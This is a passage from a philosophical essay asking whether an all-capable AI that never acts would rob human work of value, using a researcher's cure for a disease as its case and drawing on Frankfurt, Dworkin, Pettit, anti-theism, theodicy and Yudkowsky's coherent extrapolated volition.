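In all five cases, people could have the cure before year 10 without Mara, so she isn't needed in the sense of being the only way to get it so soon. If the AI that is running but never acts makes her work worthless in this respect, so does the AI that nobody has designed. But then the value was gone before anyone built the AI, so building the AI can't destroy it.

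This regress is a serious problem for step 4, which blames the loss on building the AI. An AI that never acts takes nothing from Mara by the default baseline, and by the best-use baseline she had nothing left to lose by the time people became able to build it. A defender of step 4 needs a reason why the value would disappear at the moment the AI is finished.

One possible reason is that having an ability differs from being able to acquire it. Someone who has never studied French can't speak it, though she could learn. But it is hard to see why this difference should matter to Mara. Suppose a finished AI needs eight years to warm up before it can do anything. It could deliver the cure no sooner than an AI that engineers would take eight years to build, so if she minds the finished AI, she should also mind the unbuilt one.

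Another possibility is that being needed comes in degrees, so that Mara is needed less as the alternative gets quicker and cheaper. This is more plausible, and it allows a finished AI to take something away, though very little. If the parts are already in crates, assembling them shortens the wait by a month. Most of the loss happened earlier, as people gradually learned how to build such machines, so on this version step 4 is mainly an objection to scientific progress.

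Yudkowsky objects to superintelligences on the same playing field as humans but not to distant ones, so he would probably say that the loss depends on where the AI is. But his example of Aslan, in *Amputation of Destiny*, makes it doubtful that an AI's being nearby is enough to cause the loss. Aslan left Narnia for a hundred years, during which the White Witch ruled it in perpetual winter. Yudkowsky calls this an awful thing to do. Yet a Narnian who hid a neighbour from the Witch during that century did as much good as if Aslan had never existed. If Aslan had been asleep in the next valley, with no chance of waking, the neighbour would have needed the hiding place just as badly.

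### Frankfurt's man in the background

The best-known example of a power that could intervene but never does comes from the debate about free will. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. Ordinary threats don't make a good counterexample, because someone who gives in to a threat could still have defied it and taken the punishment. So Frankfurt describes a man, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones will choose something else, he will force the action he wants, for example by hypnosis or by interfering with Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. In a footnote, Frankfurt says that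 a machine programmed to do what Black does would serve equally well. He also mentions that Nozick had used a similar example in lectures some years before.

Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Frankfurt holds that he is as responsible as he would have been without Black, and deserves the same praise. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt thinks we shouldn't give any weight, in judging someone, to a fact that plays no part in explaining why he acted.

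If Frankfurt is right, Mara deserves full credit for her cure even if a backstop AI was ready to supply it. That should reassure anyone who worries that such an AI would take away the credit for human work, but it doesn't show that she was needed. Frankfurt writes that Jones's action "is not up to him", since Black will get his way whatever Jones prefers. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) also accepts that a person can be responsible without having control. Making a difference is a matter of control. Jones makes no difference to whether the action takes place, and Mara makes none to whether her patients live if the backstop would have cured them just as soon.

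Black resembles the backstop, though, not the unused AI. Without Black, Jones would do the same thing, but he could have done something else. Removing the unused AI from Mara's story changes neither what happens nor what would have happened without her. So even with the unused AI there, Mara keeps the credit, as Jones does, and she also makes a difference, which he does not.

Philosophers still disagree about Frankfurt's case. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes, calls one reply the "flicker of freedom". On this reply, Black needs an early sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and Jones could have given that sign or not, so he keeps at least a slight alternative. Frankfurt grants something like this, since it is up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black makes him. With the machine as a backstop, Mara has the same small power to determine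 whether the cure comes from her or from the machine. That power is worth something to someone who wants to cause the cure herself, but very little to someone who wants lives to depend on her.

*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's strategy, arguing that someone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise shouldn't give it up because of such stories. If that is right, Black may reduce Jones's responsibility, and a backstop might reduce Mara's credit. But this still wouldn't support step 3, because an unused AI doesn't remove any of Mara's alternatives. She can resign, and if she does, 5,000 more people will die.

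### Options that nobody takes

Whether or not the AI makes Mara's work less necessary, it might harm her by giving her an option she would be better off without. Yudkowsky discussed such options in "Harmful Options", published on 25 December 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Harmful Options*, he thought a video game with an easier route always in view would probably be less fun, even for a player who never took that route. He also imagined a devil who makes someone miserable just by offering them things they always refuse.

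A game with a visible corridor leading past every enemy is a good model of an AI that acts on request. The player has to keep deciding not to use the corridor, and each time she loses a fight she has a reason to reconsider. Without the corridor, part of the fun of the difficult route was not having to think about whether to take it. Mara would be in a worse position than the player, because she would have a duty to ask for the cure as well as a temptation to.

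To model an AI that is never used, we have to change the game by blocking the corridor with unbreakable glass. The player can see the goal at the far end but can't get there that way. This might irritate her, but she no longer has anything to refuse, and she has to fight her way through as if there were no corridor. Yudkowsky's point is about options, and a machine that never acts, whatever happens, doesn't give anyone an option.

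The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave a more systematic account of how options can do harm in a 1982 essay, reprinted as a book chapter, *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). He was attacking the assumption, stated simply on the course page *Dworkin on Choice*, that an extra option you don't want can't make you worse off, because you don't have to take it. John Rawls had used similar reasoning to argue that people choosing the principles of a just society would want as much liberty as possible, because nobody would be forced to use it. *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) explains Dworkin's reply that other people get the liberty too, so I may object to it even if I never use mine. The same applies to an AI that answers requests. Mara can promise herself never to ask, but she can't promise that for anyone else, and the 80% chance in the table comes from other people.

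Annegarn, in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, applies Dworkin's reasons to parents who can enhance their children's genes. Making a choice takes time, information and worry. Once people know they have a choice, others can hold them responsible for not making it, and family and society may press them to choose a particular way. Dworkin also thinks it naive to suppose that "the mere presence of a choice which need not be taken" can't alter the original situation. Marriage is different when divorce is possible, even for couples who never think of separating. And if the law lets people work on the Sabbath, those who rest can no longer be sure that everyone else is resting too.

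The marriage example is the closest to Mara's research. When research was the only way to get a cure, people took it up without rejecting anything quicker. If they can ask an AI for the cure, every year of research is also a year of not asking. A reader's comment in *[SEQ RERUN] Harmful Options* helps explain what goes wrong in such cases, which is that adding an option also replaces the old one with a different one that looks the same from outside. An AI that acts on request changes what Mara does when she goes to the laboratory, because she is now turning down a cure. She has nothing to turn down if the AI never acts, so what she does stays the same.

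David Velleman developed the idea furthest in a 1992 paper, *Against the Right to Die*. He starts with cases from Dworkin and the bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling. A union leader whose members won't let him accept a pay cut can bargain from strength. If they give him permission to accept one, the employer may insist on it, and he will be worse off whether or not he agrees. Velleman's own example is an invitation to dinner. Until I invite you, you are absent from my table without having done anything. Once I invite you, you can be absent only by refusing. You might prefer coming to refusing and still wish that I had never asked. Asking first whether you would like an invitation doesn't help, since that question is just as awkward.

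Velleman uses this to argue against giving patients a general right to euthanasia. He assumes that patients never make a mistake about whether to die, so any harm must come from having the choice. A patient who has no such choice is alive by default. Once she has it, other people may see her survival as her choice and expect her to justify it. *'Alive by default'* (2019) describes this as a burden on patients who want others to see them as reasonable. Some patients might choose to die because they couldn't bear to keep justifying their survival.

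An AI available on request would similarly make Mara justify doing research, which she used to do by default. A patient's brother can now ask her why she doesn't get the cure from the machine. It is wrong to make Velleman's patient justify being alive, because nobody should have to, but the brother's question is fair and Mara has no good answer to it. If she feels worse off for having to face it, that is a poor reason to wish the AI away.

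If the AI is never used, the brother should put his question to the people who decided it would never act, though he might still put it to Mara by mistake. Velleman points out that these problems often arise because other people see you as having an option, whether or not the option makes much difference to your situation. So an unused AI could burden Mara if people wrongly believed she could call on it. That harm would come from their mistake, and she could respond by telling them the truth.

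People also have good reasons to want more options. Schmidt (2025) argues in *Do we have too much choice?* that societies should keep expanding choice far beyond what well-off people in rich countries have now. He lists Dworkin among the writers who think instead that extra choice stops being important above a certain level. One reason to expand choice is that people's tastes change in ways they don't foresee, so they do well to keep options open. Another is that they learn about themselves by trying different things. Schmidt also takes from Hurka the idea that agency requires being able to reject options. This suggests that someone who bakes her own bread when an AI would have baked it for her expresses something she couldn't have expressed without that alternative.

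Schmidt's argument applies less clearly to an AI that could do everything. He concedes that if people could already do and be nearly anything imaginable, further options might add nothing. An AI that granted every request would bring people close to that point. But he also distinguishes the value of having choices in general from the value of a particular option, such as a new treatment for vertigo. A cure for Mara's disease would have the second kind of value, even if people were tired of choosing.

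### A summit with a cable car

Suppose a climber spends two days on the north face of a mountain and finds tourists at the top who came up the other side by cable car. In an essay on why people climb, Reynolds (1978) observes that someone who only wants to reach a summit can usually find a reasonably safe and straightforward way up. So most climbers already know there is an easier route and choose a harder one anyway. Suits's account of games explains why this makes sense. As The Marginalian describes his view, a true player accepts both the goal and the rules, and is rewarded by playing rather than by winning. The tourists aren't cheating, because they never started playing, but a climber who secretly took the cable car would be, because she accepted the goal without the rules.

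Nobody needed Ines to reach the top, so her climb shows only that a climb can still be an achievement when there is an easier route. To test whether she can be needed, we can imagine that she is carrying insulin to the warden of a hut at the summit, who will die if it doesn't arrive by tomorrow night. If the cable car is running and the next cabin would bring the insulin anyway, the warden doesn't depend on her. If the company has closed the line for the winter and won't open it for any reason, he depends on her completely, even though the cable and cabins are the same as before.

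Suppose that halfway up, with the line closed, Ines looks at the motionless cabins and decides that her errand no longer matters because a machine could have done it in ten minutes. Her mistake could kill the person who needs the insulin she is carrying. She has every right to be angry with the company for making her risk her life when it could have sent a cabin, but her anger makes sense only because the insulin has to get there and nobody else will bring it.

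### Losing heart

Even so, Ines might feel disheartened when she first sees the pylons, and Mara might when she hears about the AI. This feeling is probably much of the reason Step 3 is appealing. But a person can lose the motivation to do something that is as valuable as ever, as often happens in depression, so the feeling alone is weak evidence that the value has gone.

We can separate the two by varying what exists and what Mara believes. In one case, the AI sits in a sealed vault and she never hears of it. She works as cheerfully as before and saves 5,000 people. If the AI's existence took away the value of her work, she would have suffered a great loss that made no difference to her life or anyone else's. In another case, there is no AI, but a hoax convinces her that there is, and she can hardly bring herself to go to the laboratory. She has lost her motivation even though no machine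 has made her work less necessary, so the discouragement depends on her belief. This fits what Lee Sedol said about AlphaGo and Lederman's judgement that an unknown alien with penicillin would have taken nothing from Fleming.

Discouragement can still do serious damage. If it slows Mara down so that the cure comes in year 11, another 1,000 people die, although the AI has done nothing. If she gives up, 5,000 die. Her own life may also go worse, since ten years of dreary research are worse for her than ten absorbing ones. So a weaker version of step 4 could be true, in which building the AI harms people by discouraging them. But that is a prediction about how people would react, and it needs evidence. The Go professionals who carried on and improved after AlphaGo are some evidence against it, though no lives depended on how well they played.

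The AI's existence can even increase Mara's importance. Suppose the news of the AI discourages all the other researchers, so that without her they would find the cure in year 18 instead of year 15, but Mara still finds it in year 10. She now saves 8,000 people, 3,000 more than if nobody had built the AI.

Whether it would be reasonable for her to lose heart depends on what she believes. If she thinks her patients will recover anyway, she is wrong, and a colleague can explain the arithmetic. If she suspects that the AI may act one day, her discouragement should be proportional to the chance of that, and a small chance shouldn't stop her from working. But suppose she understands that the AI will never act and that 5,000 people depend on her, and she still can't care about her work because a machine could have done it in a day. No fact about the patients will change her mind, because she wants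 there to be nothing in the world that could have done the work faster. It is possible to want that, but the regress shows how much it would require. People would have to dismantle the AI, forget how to build it, and be unable to work it out again before year 10.

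## Living alongside a power that could always step in

If an unused AI leaves Mara's work as valuable as before, can an unused power ever do harm? Philosophers have argued about this in the case of a slave owner who never gives an order and in the case of God.

### The kindly master

Suppose a slave has a master who lets her do whatever she likes. She picks her own work, marries the man she loves and travels where she wants, and in forty years her master never stops her. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an idea of freedom that goes back to the Roman republic, thinks she still isn't free, because she does all of this only with her master's permission. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, she would be as free as anyone.

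Pettit calls her condition *domination*. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone dominates your choice if he can interfere in it more or less at will. He interferes if he removes one of your options, replaces it, misleads you about it or credibly threatens to do one of these things. In Pettit's original definition, which Gädeke (2019) quotes in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, the dominating person can interfere "on an arbitrary basis", where "arbitrary" means unchecked, not unjust. So an employer who could sack a worker for his political opinions dominates him even if she lets him say what he likes, though he will worry more if she seems likely to use her power.

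Pettit objects most to such powers when they cover the *basic liberties*, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. The law protects these liberties well enough when people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

This is the best precedent for step 3. If a master's unused power can take away a slave's freedom, perhaps an AI's unused power can take away Mara's efficacy.

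### Losing freedom without losing efficacy

Suppose a child falls into a river and the slave pulls him out when nobody else is near. Her master could have forbidden it but wouldn't have, and the child is alive because of her. She isn't free, but she has made as much difference as a free woman would have.

The opposite can also happen if the citizens of a country have full and equal control of an AI and tell it to cure every disease. Nobody dominates Mara, but her patients no longer need her. This is possible because her freedom depends on what other people could do to her, while the difference she makes depends on what would have happened without her.

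In a sense the AI does interfere with Mara, because it removes her option of curing those patients, as any rival who got there first would. But Pettit counts a choice as a basic liberty only if everyone can enjoy it at the same time. Doing medical research can meet that condition, but being the person on whom the cure depends can't, because not everyone can be that person.

The defender can still use Pettit's point that the slave does as she likes only while her master is willing. Similarly, Mara makes a difference only while the people who control the AI are willing to leave it idle. Perhaps people want to be able to make a difference without depending on someone else's permission. That is more sensible than wishing that nothing else could have done the job. A researcher whose funder could hand her project to a bigger laboratory at any time has reason to be uneasy, even if the funder never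 does it.

But this gives the defender only a weaker version of step 3, in which the AI makes Mara's contribution less secure but no smaller. This version doesn't apply if the AI's builders have destroyed the only means of starting it. It also applies to a world without AI, where a billionaire could always decide to pay for a rival laboratory.

Pettit also gives a reason why finishing the machine should matter, which the defender lacked when we compared a running AI with one in crates. He distinguishes being under an agent's power from facing the possibility that such an agent might appear. Only an agent who already has the power, and knows it, dominates you. People who have only the plans for an AI don't yet have its power over anyone, but people who have the running machine may. Depending on whom the machine would obey, people can therefore lose their freedom at the moment it is finished,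 even if nobody ever uses it.

### Whether anyone could be free in this sense

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit has set a standard for freedom that nobody could meet. He imagines a slave with three masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do it together. If one wants to and the others refuse, the slave is at the mercy of the two who refuse, because either could change her mind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree if all three are kind, since only one master's wishes have changed and the slave would still be wise to keep them all happy.

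Simpson also gives a real example. In parts of rural India, upper-caste villagers have lynched Dalits, whom they regarded as untouchable, for drawing water from a shared well. Suppose every villager there comes to reject caste, so that a Dalit man can draw water without thinking about danger. Only his neighbours' convictions now keep them from attacking him, and Pettit says other people's goodwill isn't enough to make someone free.

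In any society, some group could overpower any individual if its members acted together. The state can protect people from such groups, but then someone has to be able to restrain the state. Pettit assigns this role to the people as a whole, but a people strong enough to restrain a state could also overpower any one of its members. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free without relying on the virtue of others.

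Niko Kolodny presses a similar objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023), and he also thinks Pettit has misidentified what is wrong with slavery. For Kolodny, the main wrong is that one person stands beneath another as an inferior. Pettit reports that Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can stand above or below each other in this way. If so, an idle AI couldn't make anyone its inferior, though its owners might.

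Pettit replies that people who could join forces don't yet have power over you as a group. If the customers in a café are hostile racists, they dominate a newcomer only if each knows that the others would back him up. If they don't know this, there is only a danger that they will find out. He adds that the people as a whole can act together only in ways for which they have a shared plan. The rules of the road give drivers a shared plan for avoiding collisions, but not for attacking cyclists. Elections and courts likewise let citizens restrain a government without letting them gang up on one person.

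This is a good answer to the charge that everyone is always unfree, but Simpson is still partly right. In the reformed village, nobody expects the neighbours to join in an attack, so Pettit can say that the man at the well is free. But the neighbours would refuse to join in because they have rejected caste, so his freedom rests partly on their virtue.

### Control by the people affected

Pettit's remedy for domination is to put power under the control of the people subject to it. Simpson illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but on terms he set, so she doesn't dominate him.

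Controlling a state is harder, because citizens disagree about what they want it to do. Pettit would have a constitution stop the state from fencing people in or singling them out. Citizens would have an equal say in choosing who governs, and could challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and in the streets. If the state then decided to build a prison near someone's home, that person should have good reason to think it was just tough luck and not necessarily a sign of ill will.

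Citizens could control an all-capable AI in the same way, and then nobody would have to fear its owners. But this wouldn't secure Mara's efficacy, because however fairly the citizens decide, what they would have the AI do without her determines how many lives depend on her.

The tough-luck test also offers little to her patients. Suppose a fair vote leaves the AI idle so that researchers will still have important work. The voters feel no hostility towards the 1,000 people who will die next year, so those people can't complain of domination, but they can still complain that the decision will kill them.

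### Whether it would be good if God existed

The debate about God comes closer to step 3, because some philosophers object to God's existence rather than to anything he might do. Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote that he hopes there is no God, adding, "I don't want the universe to be like that." In *Should We Want God to Exist?*, Kahane (2011) calls this attitude *anti-theism* and explains why it might be correct. An anti-theist thinks that even a perfectly good God would make things worse by existing.

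In *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, Kahane describes several drawbacks of God's existence. If God knows everything, nobody has complete privacy. If he made us to play a part in his plan, we are never fully independent or his moral equals. God does nothing wrong by being omniscient, because he can't help it. For most people, these drawbacks might be small compared with the benefits, but Kahane suggests that for someone who has built her life around independence, God's existence could "rob it of meaning".

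Penner (2015), in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, turns this suggestion into a formal argument. Suppose a woman believes that she needs certain goods to have a meaningful life, and that God's existence would prevent her from having some of them. Since it is rational to want a meaningful life, it is rational for her to prefer that God doesn't exist.

Penner raises two objections to a person who thinks God's existence would deprive her of the independence she needs. First, she may be wrong about what she needs, since people often get everything they wanted and find it unsatisfying. Second, even if God exists, she can have a great deal of independence, which may be enough. Nobody has complete independence anyway, since we all depend on others for our existence.

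Both objections apply to Mara. Once the AI had cured everyone, she might find that she didn't need patients to depend on her. She might also be content to keep most of her efficacy, for example if a small chance that the AI would act reduced the number of people she expected to save from 5,000 to 4,500.

Penner also discusses a case from the philosopher Klaas Kraay, in which God's existence makes a parent's life meaningless but guarantees her children eternal bliss. It seems selfish of her to wish God did not exist. Penner doubts that a perfectly good God could put her in that position, but an AI could easily put Mara in a similar one, where she loses the work that gave her life meaning but her patients live.

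Kraay and Chris Dragos argue more generally against anti-theism. A perfectly good God would permit an evil only to secure a greater good or prevent a greater evil, so something must outweigh any bad effect of his existence. Kahane replies that God and the anti-theist compare different worlds. When God decides whether to create people, he compares a world that contains both him and people with one that contains only him. The anti-theist compares that same world with one that contains only people. God never chooses between the anti-theist's two worlds, so his goodness doesn't guarantee that his existence is for the best.

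Kahane's reply doesn't carry over to an AI. *The Value Question in Metaphysics* explains that many theists believe God exists necessarily, and some atheists believe he couldn't exist. But an AI exists only if people build it, so its builders choose between a world with it and one without it. If they were perfectly good and knew everything, they would build it only if the benefits outweighed the losses. Real builders are neither, but we can hold them responsible for a loss that nobody could blame on God.

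The analogy fails in other ways too. An AI that never acts need not know anyone's thoughts, did not create us and has no plan for our lives, so it needn't have the drawbacks that Kahane describes. None of those drawbacks is a loss of efficacy. If God exists, people have never had complete privacy, but they do have efficacy now and would lose it to an AI that acted. Someone can still reasonably object to the AI's existence, as to God's, without accusing it of doing anything wrong. But she has to say what she loses because it exists, and the lives that depend on Mara still depend on her while the AI is unused.

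According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, philosophers haven't agreed on whether God's existence would be good, though the argument about meaningful lives is the most promising for anti-theism. Kahane (2018), in *If There Is a Hole, It Is Not God Shaped*, adds that the things that make God attractive, such as cosmic justice and life after death, could exist without him. On this view the best possible worlds are godless, much as Yudkowsky would prefer the Culture's wealth and health without the Minds. But Mara's patients can get a cure tomorrow only from the AI, and without it they would have to wait ten years for hers.

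### The price of leaving the AI idle

The people who leave the AI idle let 10,000 patients die waiting for Mara's cure, which then saves 5,000.

Philosophers of religion have long asked whether anything could justify not stepping in, because God could presumably cure every disease and evidently doesn't. In *The Existence of God* (1979) and *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), Richard Swinburne argues that God leaves evils in the world so that people have real responsibility for each other. He thinks it is good to be trusted with something important, but that you have only been trusted with it if things will go badly when you fail. If God stepped in whenever people failed, they would be like a child whose parents give her jobs and then quietly redo them. Disease, on his view, gives people a real choice between looking after the sick and neglecting them. Swinburne is defending something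 very close to the value of making a difference.

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), John Hick argues that God made people unfinished because virtues they develop by facing real difficulties are worth more than virtues he could have given them ready-made. Hick imagines a world where nobody can be hurt and a murderer's knife turns to paper in his hand. Nobody there could be brave, since there would be nothing to fear, and people would have few occasions to be kind.

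Hick's argument gives less support to leaving the AI idle. People can develop patience and courage by learning the violin or climbing a mountain, without anyone's life depending on them. It is harder to see how they could learn compassion if nobody suffered, but the suffering wouldn't have to be fatal, and there wouldn't have to be as much of it as there is now.

The obvious objection to both arguments is that they treat victims as a means to other people's benefit. Kahane quotes the philosopher Eleonore Stump, who holds that a good God could allow an evil only if it brought a net benefit to the person who suffers it. Mara's patients would get no such benefit from dying so that she can have an important job.

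Swinburne replies that being of use to others is a great good, even for someone who didn't choose it. He also thinks that because God gave us our lives, he has rights over us that we don't have over each other, as long as he makes each life good on the whole. Hick hopes that people will finish growing in a life after death. The AI's owners can't say any of this, because they didn't give the patients their lives and can't compensate them after they die. Even if being of use is a great good, a patient could fairly ask why he has to die to be of use when Mara can do it by curing people.

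A defender of restraint could argue from risk instead. We let people drive, although some of them will die, because nearly everyone benefits and nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. In a world of eight billion people, a disease that kills 1,000 a year gives the average person a one in eight million chance of dying from it each year. Someone might reasonably accept that risk to live in a world where medical research still mattered.

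This is a decent argument for leaving one rare disease to Mara. But an AI that could do everything could cure all the other diseases too. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If the AI left every disease alone, the average person's yearly risk of dying from one would be around 1 in 150, which is a large risk to accept for the sake of interesting work. The argument also doesn't work for people who are already ill, because they know who the victims will be.

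### When the emergencies are over

Yudkowsky would let the AI do the rescuing. He denies that rescue can give life a lasting meaning, and he says in *Amputation of Destiny* that if life were only about ending suffering, we might as well end life. Similarly, if the Culture's people need good works to justify their lives, their lives must already lack something.

Rescue can't be the only thing that makes life worthwhile, because then there would be no point in rescuing anyone. But rescuing others can still give a particular person's life meaning for as long as it lasts. A doctor may work for forty years without running out of patients, though she would be a bad doctor if she wanted people to stay ill so that she could keep treating them.

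This suggests the AI should deal with the emergencies first and hold back afterwards. But the more an outcome matters, the more it would mean to Mara that it depended on her, and the harder it would be to justify leaving it to her. If the AI took over everything urgent, the outcomes left to people might be too trivial to satisfy anyone who wants to make a difference.

Kahane's distinction between suffering an evil and lacking a good offers a way out. We would like to be able to fly like angels, but we aren't victims because we can't. Nor is anyone a victim because a great opera is still unwritten or a distant planet still has no city. These things could matter to millions of people, and if the AI left them alone, they would depend on what people did. Swinburne's argument works much better for goods like these, since people would be responsible for something important and nobody would die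 if they failed.

People would still lose something while the AI waited. Opera lovers would have fewer operas to listen to, and some might reasonably resent it. People would also disagree about what counts as an emergency. Cancer obviously does, but loneliness and a child's unhappiness at school are more doubtful. Ageing probably counts, because it contributes to most deaths. If the AI ended ageing, holding back on everything else would do less harm, because a fifty-year delay matters less to someone who expects to live for a thousand years.

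### Whether people would keep to it

Even if restraint were defensible, people might not keep to it. Zubon, the reader who worried about a person raised to the machine's level, argued that out of six billion people, at least one would immediately want to be raised that way. The same reasoning applies to people who could switch on an idle AI. Suppose a million people have access to the switch, and each has a one in a million chance of using it each year. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that somebody will use it in the first year.

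The obvious precaution is to give fewer people access and require them to act together. Simpson describes a nuclear missile that three officials can launch only by turning their keys at the same moment. If three people held keys to the AI, and each had a one in ten chance of wanting to turn his in a given year, the chance that all three would want to would be one in a thousand, again assuming they decide independently. But their decisions probably wouldn't be independent, because a deadly new virus would give all three the same reason to act.

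We might want them to turn their keys in just that situation. But then the AI is a backstop for emergencies, and if it would act promptly, Mara's work on the virus would make little difference.

Outside emergencies, the main threat to restraint is competition. If two architects want to design the same concert hall and one secretly uses the AI, the other loses the commission and will be tempted to use it next time. So someone has to enforce the rule against using it. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay thinks that human societies need machines like the Minds for protection, because some people will always try to overturn an arrangement that benefits everyone else. But an AI that enforces the rule is itself being used, and whoever controls it has the kind of power over others that worries Pettit.

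The builders could make restraint last by ensuring nobody can ever switch the AI on. But then nobody could use it against a new plague, even if everyone wanted to, and people would have no control over a decision that might kill them. If people keep the ability to switch it on, restraint lasts only as long as enough of them are willing to leave it off. Parents whose child catches the plague won't be willing, and it would be hard to tell them they are wrong.

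## What coherent extrapolated volition would do with this value

Whether an AI should cure Mara's patients or leave them to her depends partly on how much people want their actions to matter, and on whether they would still want that after thinking it through. The builders of a CEV system would leave both questions to the AI, which would work out what humanity would want and then do it, even if that meant shutting itself down. This makes CEV the hardest case for step 4, the claim that building an all-capable AI destroys part of what its builders meant it to serve. If people care about efficacy, a CEV system that works properly should find that out before it does anything else.

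### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky explains *volition* with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A. His volition is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would choose under better conditions, such as knowing more.

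Someone who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. If she tells him, he can pick the right box himself, whereas if she moves the diamond, he gets it and wrongly believes that he guessed correctly. We can know that Fred wants the diamond without knowing which kind of help he would prefer, so an AI would have to extrapolate that too.

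CEV does this for everybody alive. The AI asks what people would want under four conditions:

- *If we knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way if he had another week to think.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Really he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less, so the AI should ignore the wish.
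- *If we had grown up farther together.* The AI should imagine people arguing with and influencing each other, because nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.

People can also have wishes about the extrapolation itself. If Fred wouldn't want a certain desire to count, the AI should leave it out.

### How much agreement the AI needs

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong when an AI extrapolates. *Spread* is high when the AI can't predict what someone would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about box B as soon as he heard the facts, so the distance is short. It would be longer if he needed years of education to understand, and longest if he never could.

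Mara has two conflicting wishes, to have her patients cured and to play a part in curing them, so she complains whether or not the AI cures them. That can make her look muddled, but unlike the man with the banana, who rejects whatever he gets, she can say which wish matters more to her. If she would rather lose her part in the cure than lose the patients, the AI should cure them.

The wishes of many people *cohere* when they agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from one. Yudkowsky supposes that our unimaginably distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. That is a reason to stop people destroying cheesecake, but not a good reason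 to fill our lives with it. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

The extra weight on objections seems to favour people who want the AI to hold back. But Mara's patients object to dying as strongly as anyone objects to the AI, so the rule doesn't settle which outcome the AI should prevent.

### A starting procedure or a place to live

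While finishing the paper, Yudkowsky realised that he had mixed up two uses of CEV. As an initial dynamic, it works out what humanity would want to run, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. As a "Nice Place to Live", it stays and shapes the world that people live in. He wrote in the paper that it was "already obsolete" after two days, and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

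He had proposed that the AI's influence should depend on how far people's wishes cohered. After the correction, he thought this rule belonged mainly to a Nice Place to Live. If the first AI always had to find a compromise, people might never agree strongly enough to correct its programmers' mistakes. He therefore wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the starting procedure outright. A minority that cares about efficacy can't count on a compromise at that stage.

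He kept the idea. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement, says that CEV is too difficult for the first advanced AI anyone builds, and that the builders should start with an AI that performs a limited task and gets humanity out of immediate danger. It also says that when people agree about some things and not others, a CEV system should act on what they agree about. For example, if nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips but they would disagree about pizza toppings, the system should stop the AI and leave the toppings alone.

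Mara has much less to fear from a starting procedure than from a permanent helper. The AI might run for an afternoon, work out that people would want it to cure a few diseases, cure them and stop. She would lose her part in those cures, but other problems would still depend on people. Yudkowsky thought of CEV, even as a Nice Place to Live, as a temporary breathing space in which humanity could grow up.

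### What CEV offers someone who wants to matter

Yudkowsky lists self-reliance among the things he values, and he wanted CEV to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny". He gives two reasons to think it would. People would begin to vote directly once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Humanity would also never hand its future to an external god, because the AI would be carrying out humanity's own wishes.

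Direct voting would give people real power as a group, although one vote among eight billion would almost never make a difference. Until people vote directly, the AI acts on what they would decide, not on what they do decide. This makes it much like Nozick's result machine, which produces whatever Mara would have produced, but does it while she is out sailing. The future depends on what people are like and hardly at all on what they do. Someone who would refuse the result machine shouldn't think that CEV leaves her in charge. Yudkowsky says he would enjoy knowing that his choices had played a role in the extrapolation, because it would give "a sense of meaning and participation", but he doesn't think CEV needs this to work.

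He also guesses that people would want limited help from the AI, which would give civilisation "emergency first aid" but "not do humanity's work on our behalf". That would suit Mara in many areas, though probably not in medicine. He would not build this guess into the AI as a rule, because programmers who fix the answer in advance take the decision away from everyone else.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the possible shutdown follows from doing what people would want, since they might not want an AI to carry out their extrapolated wishes at all. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post that was online by 2012, comes close to saying that they would want a shutdown. It argues that people's curiosity would suffer if an AI could work everything out for them. In the comments, its author adds that a researcher could hardly expect praise for figuring out how intelligence works when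 a CEV system existed, and that the AI "would have to turn itself off" to solve the problem.

Several readers answered that this was no objection to CEV, because if the loss mattered enough, the AI would remove itself or at least stop taking requests. One suggested that it might solve a problem for humanity only after humanity had solved a different one. Another worried that by the time the AI had worked out that people wanted real problems, they might already have lost the chance to have any. That would be true if the AI's existence alone stopped people's actions from mattering. But their actions make the same difference as before if the AI isn't used, so a CEV system that works out what people want before it acts can still give it to them.

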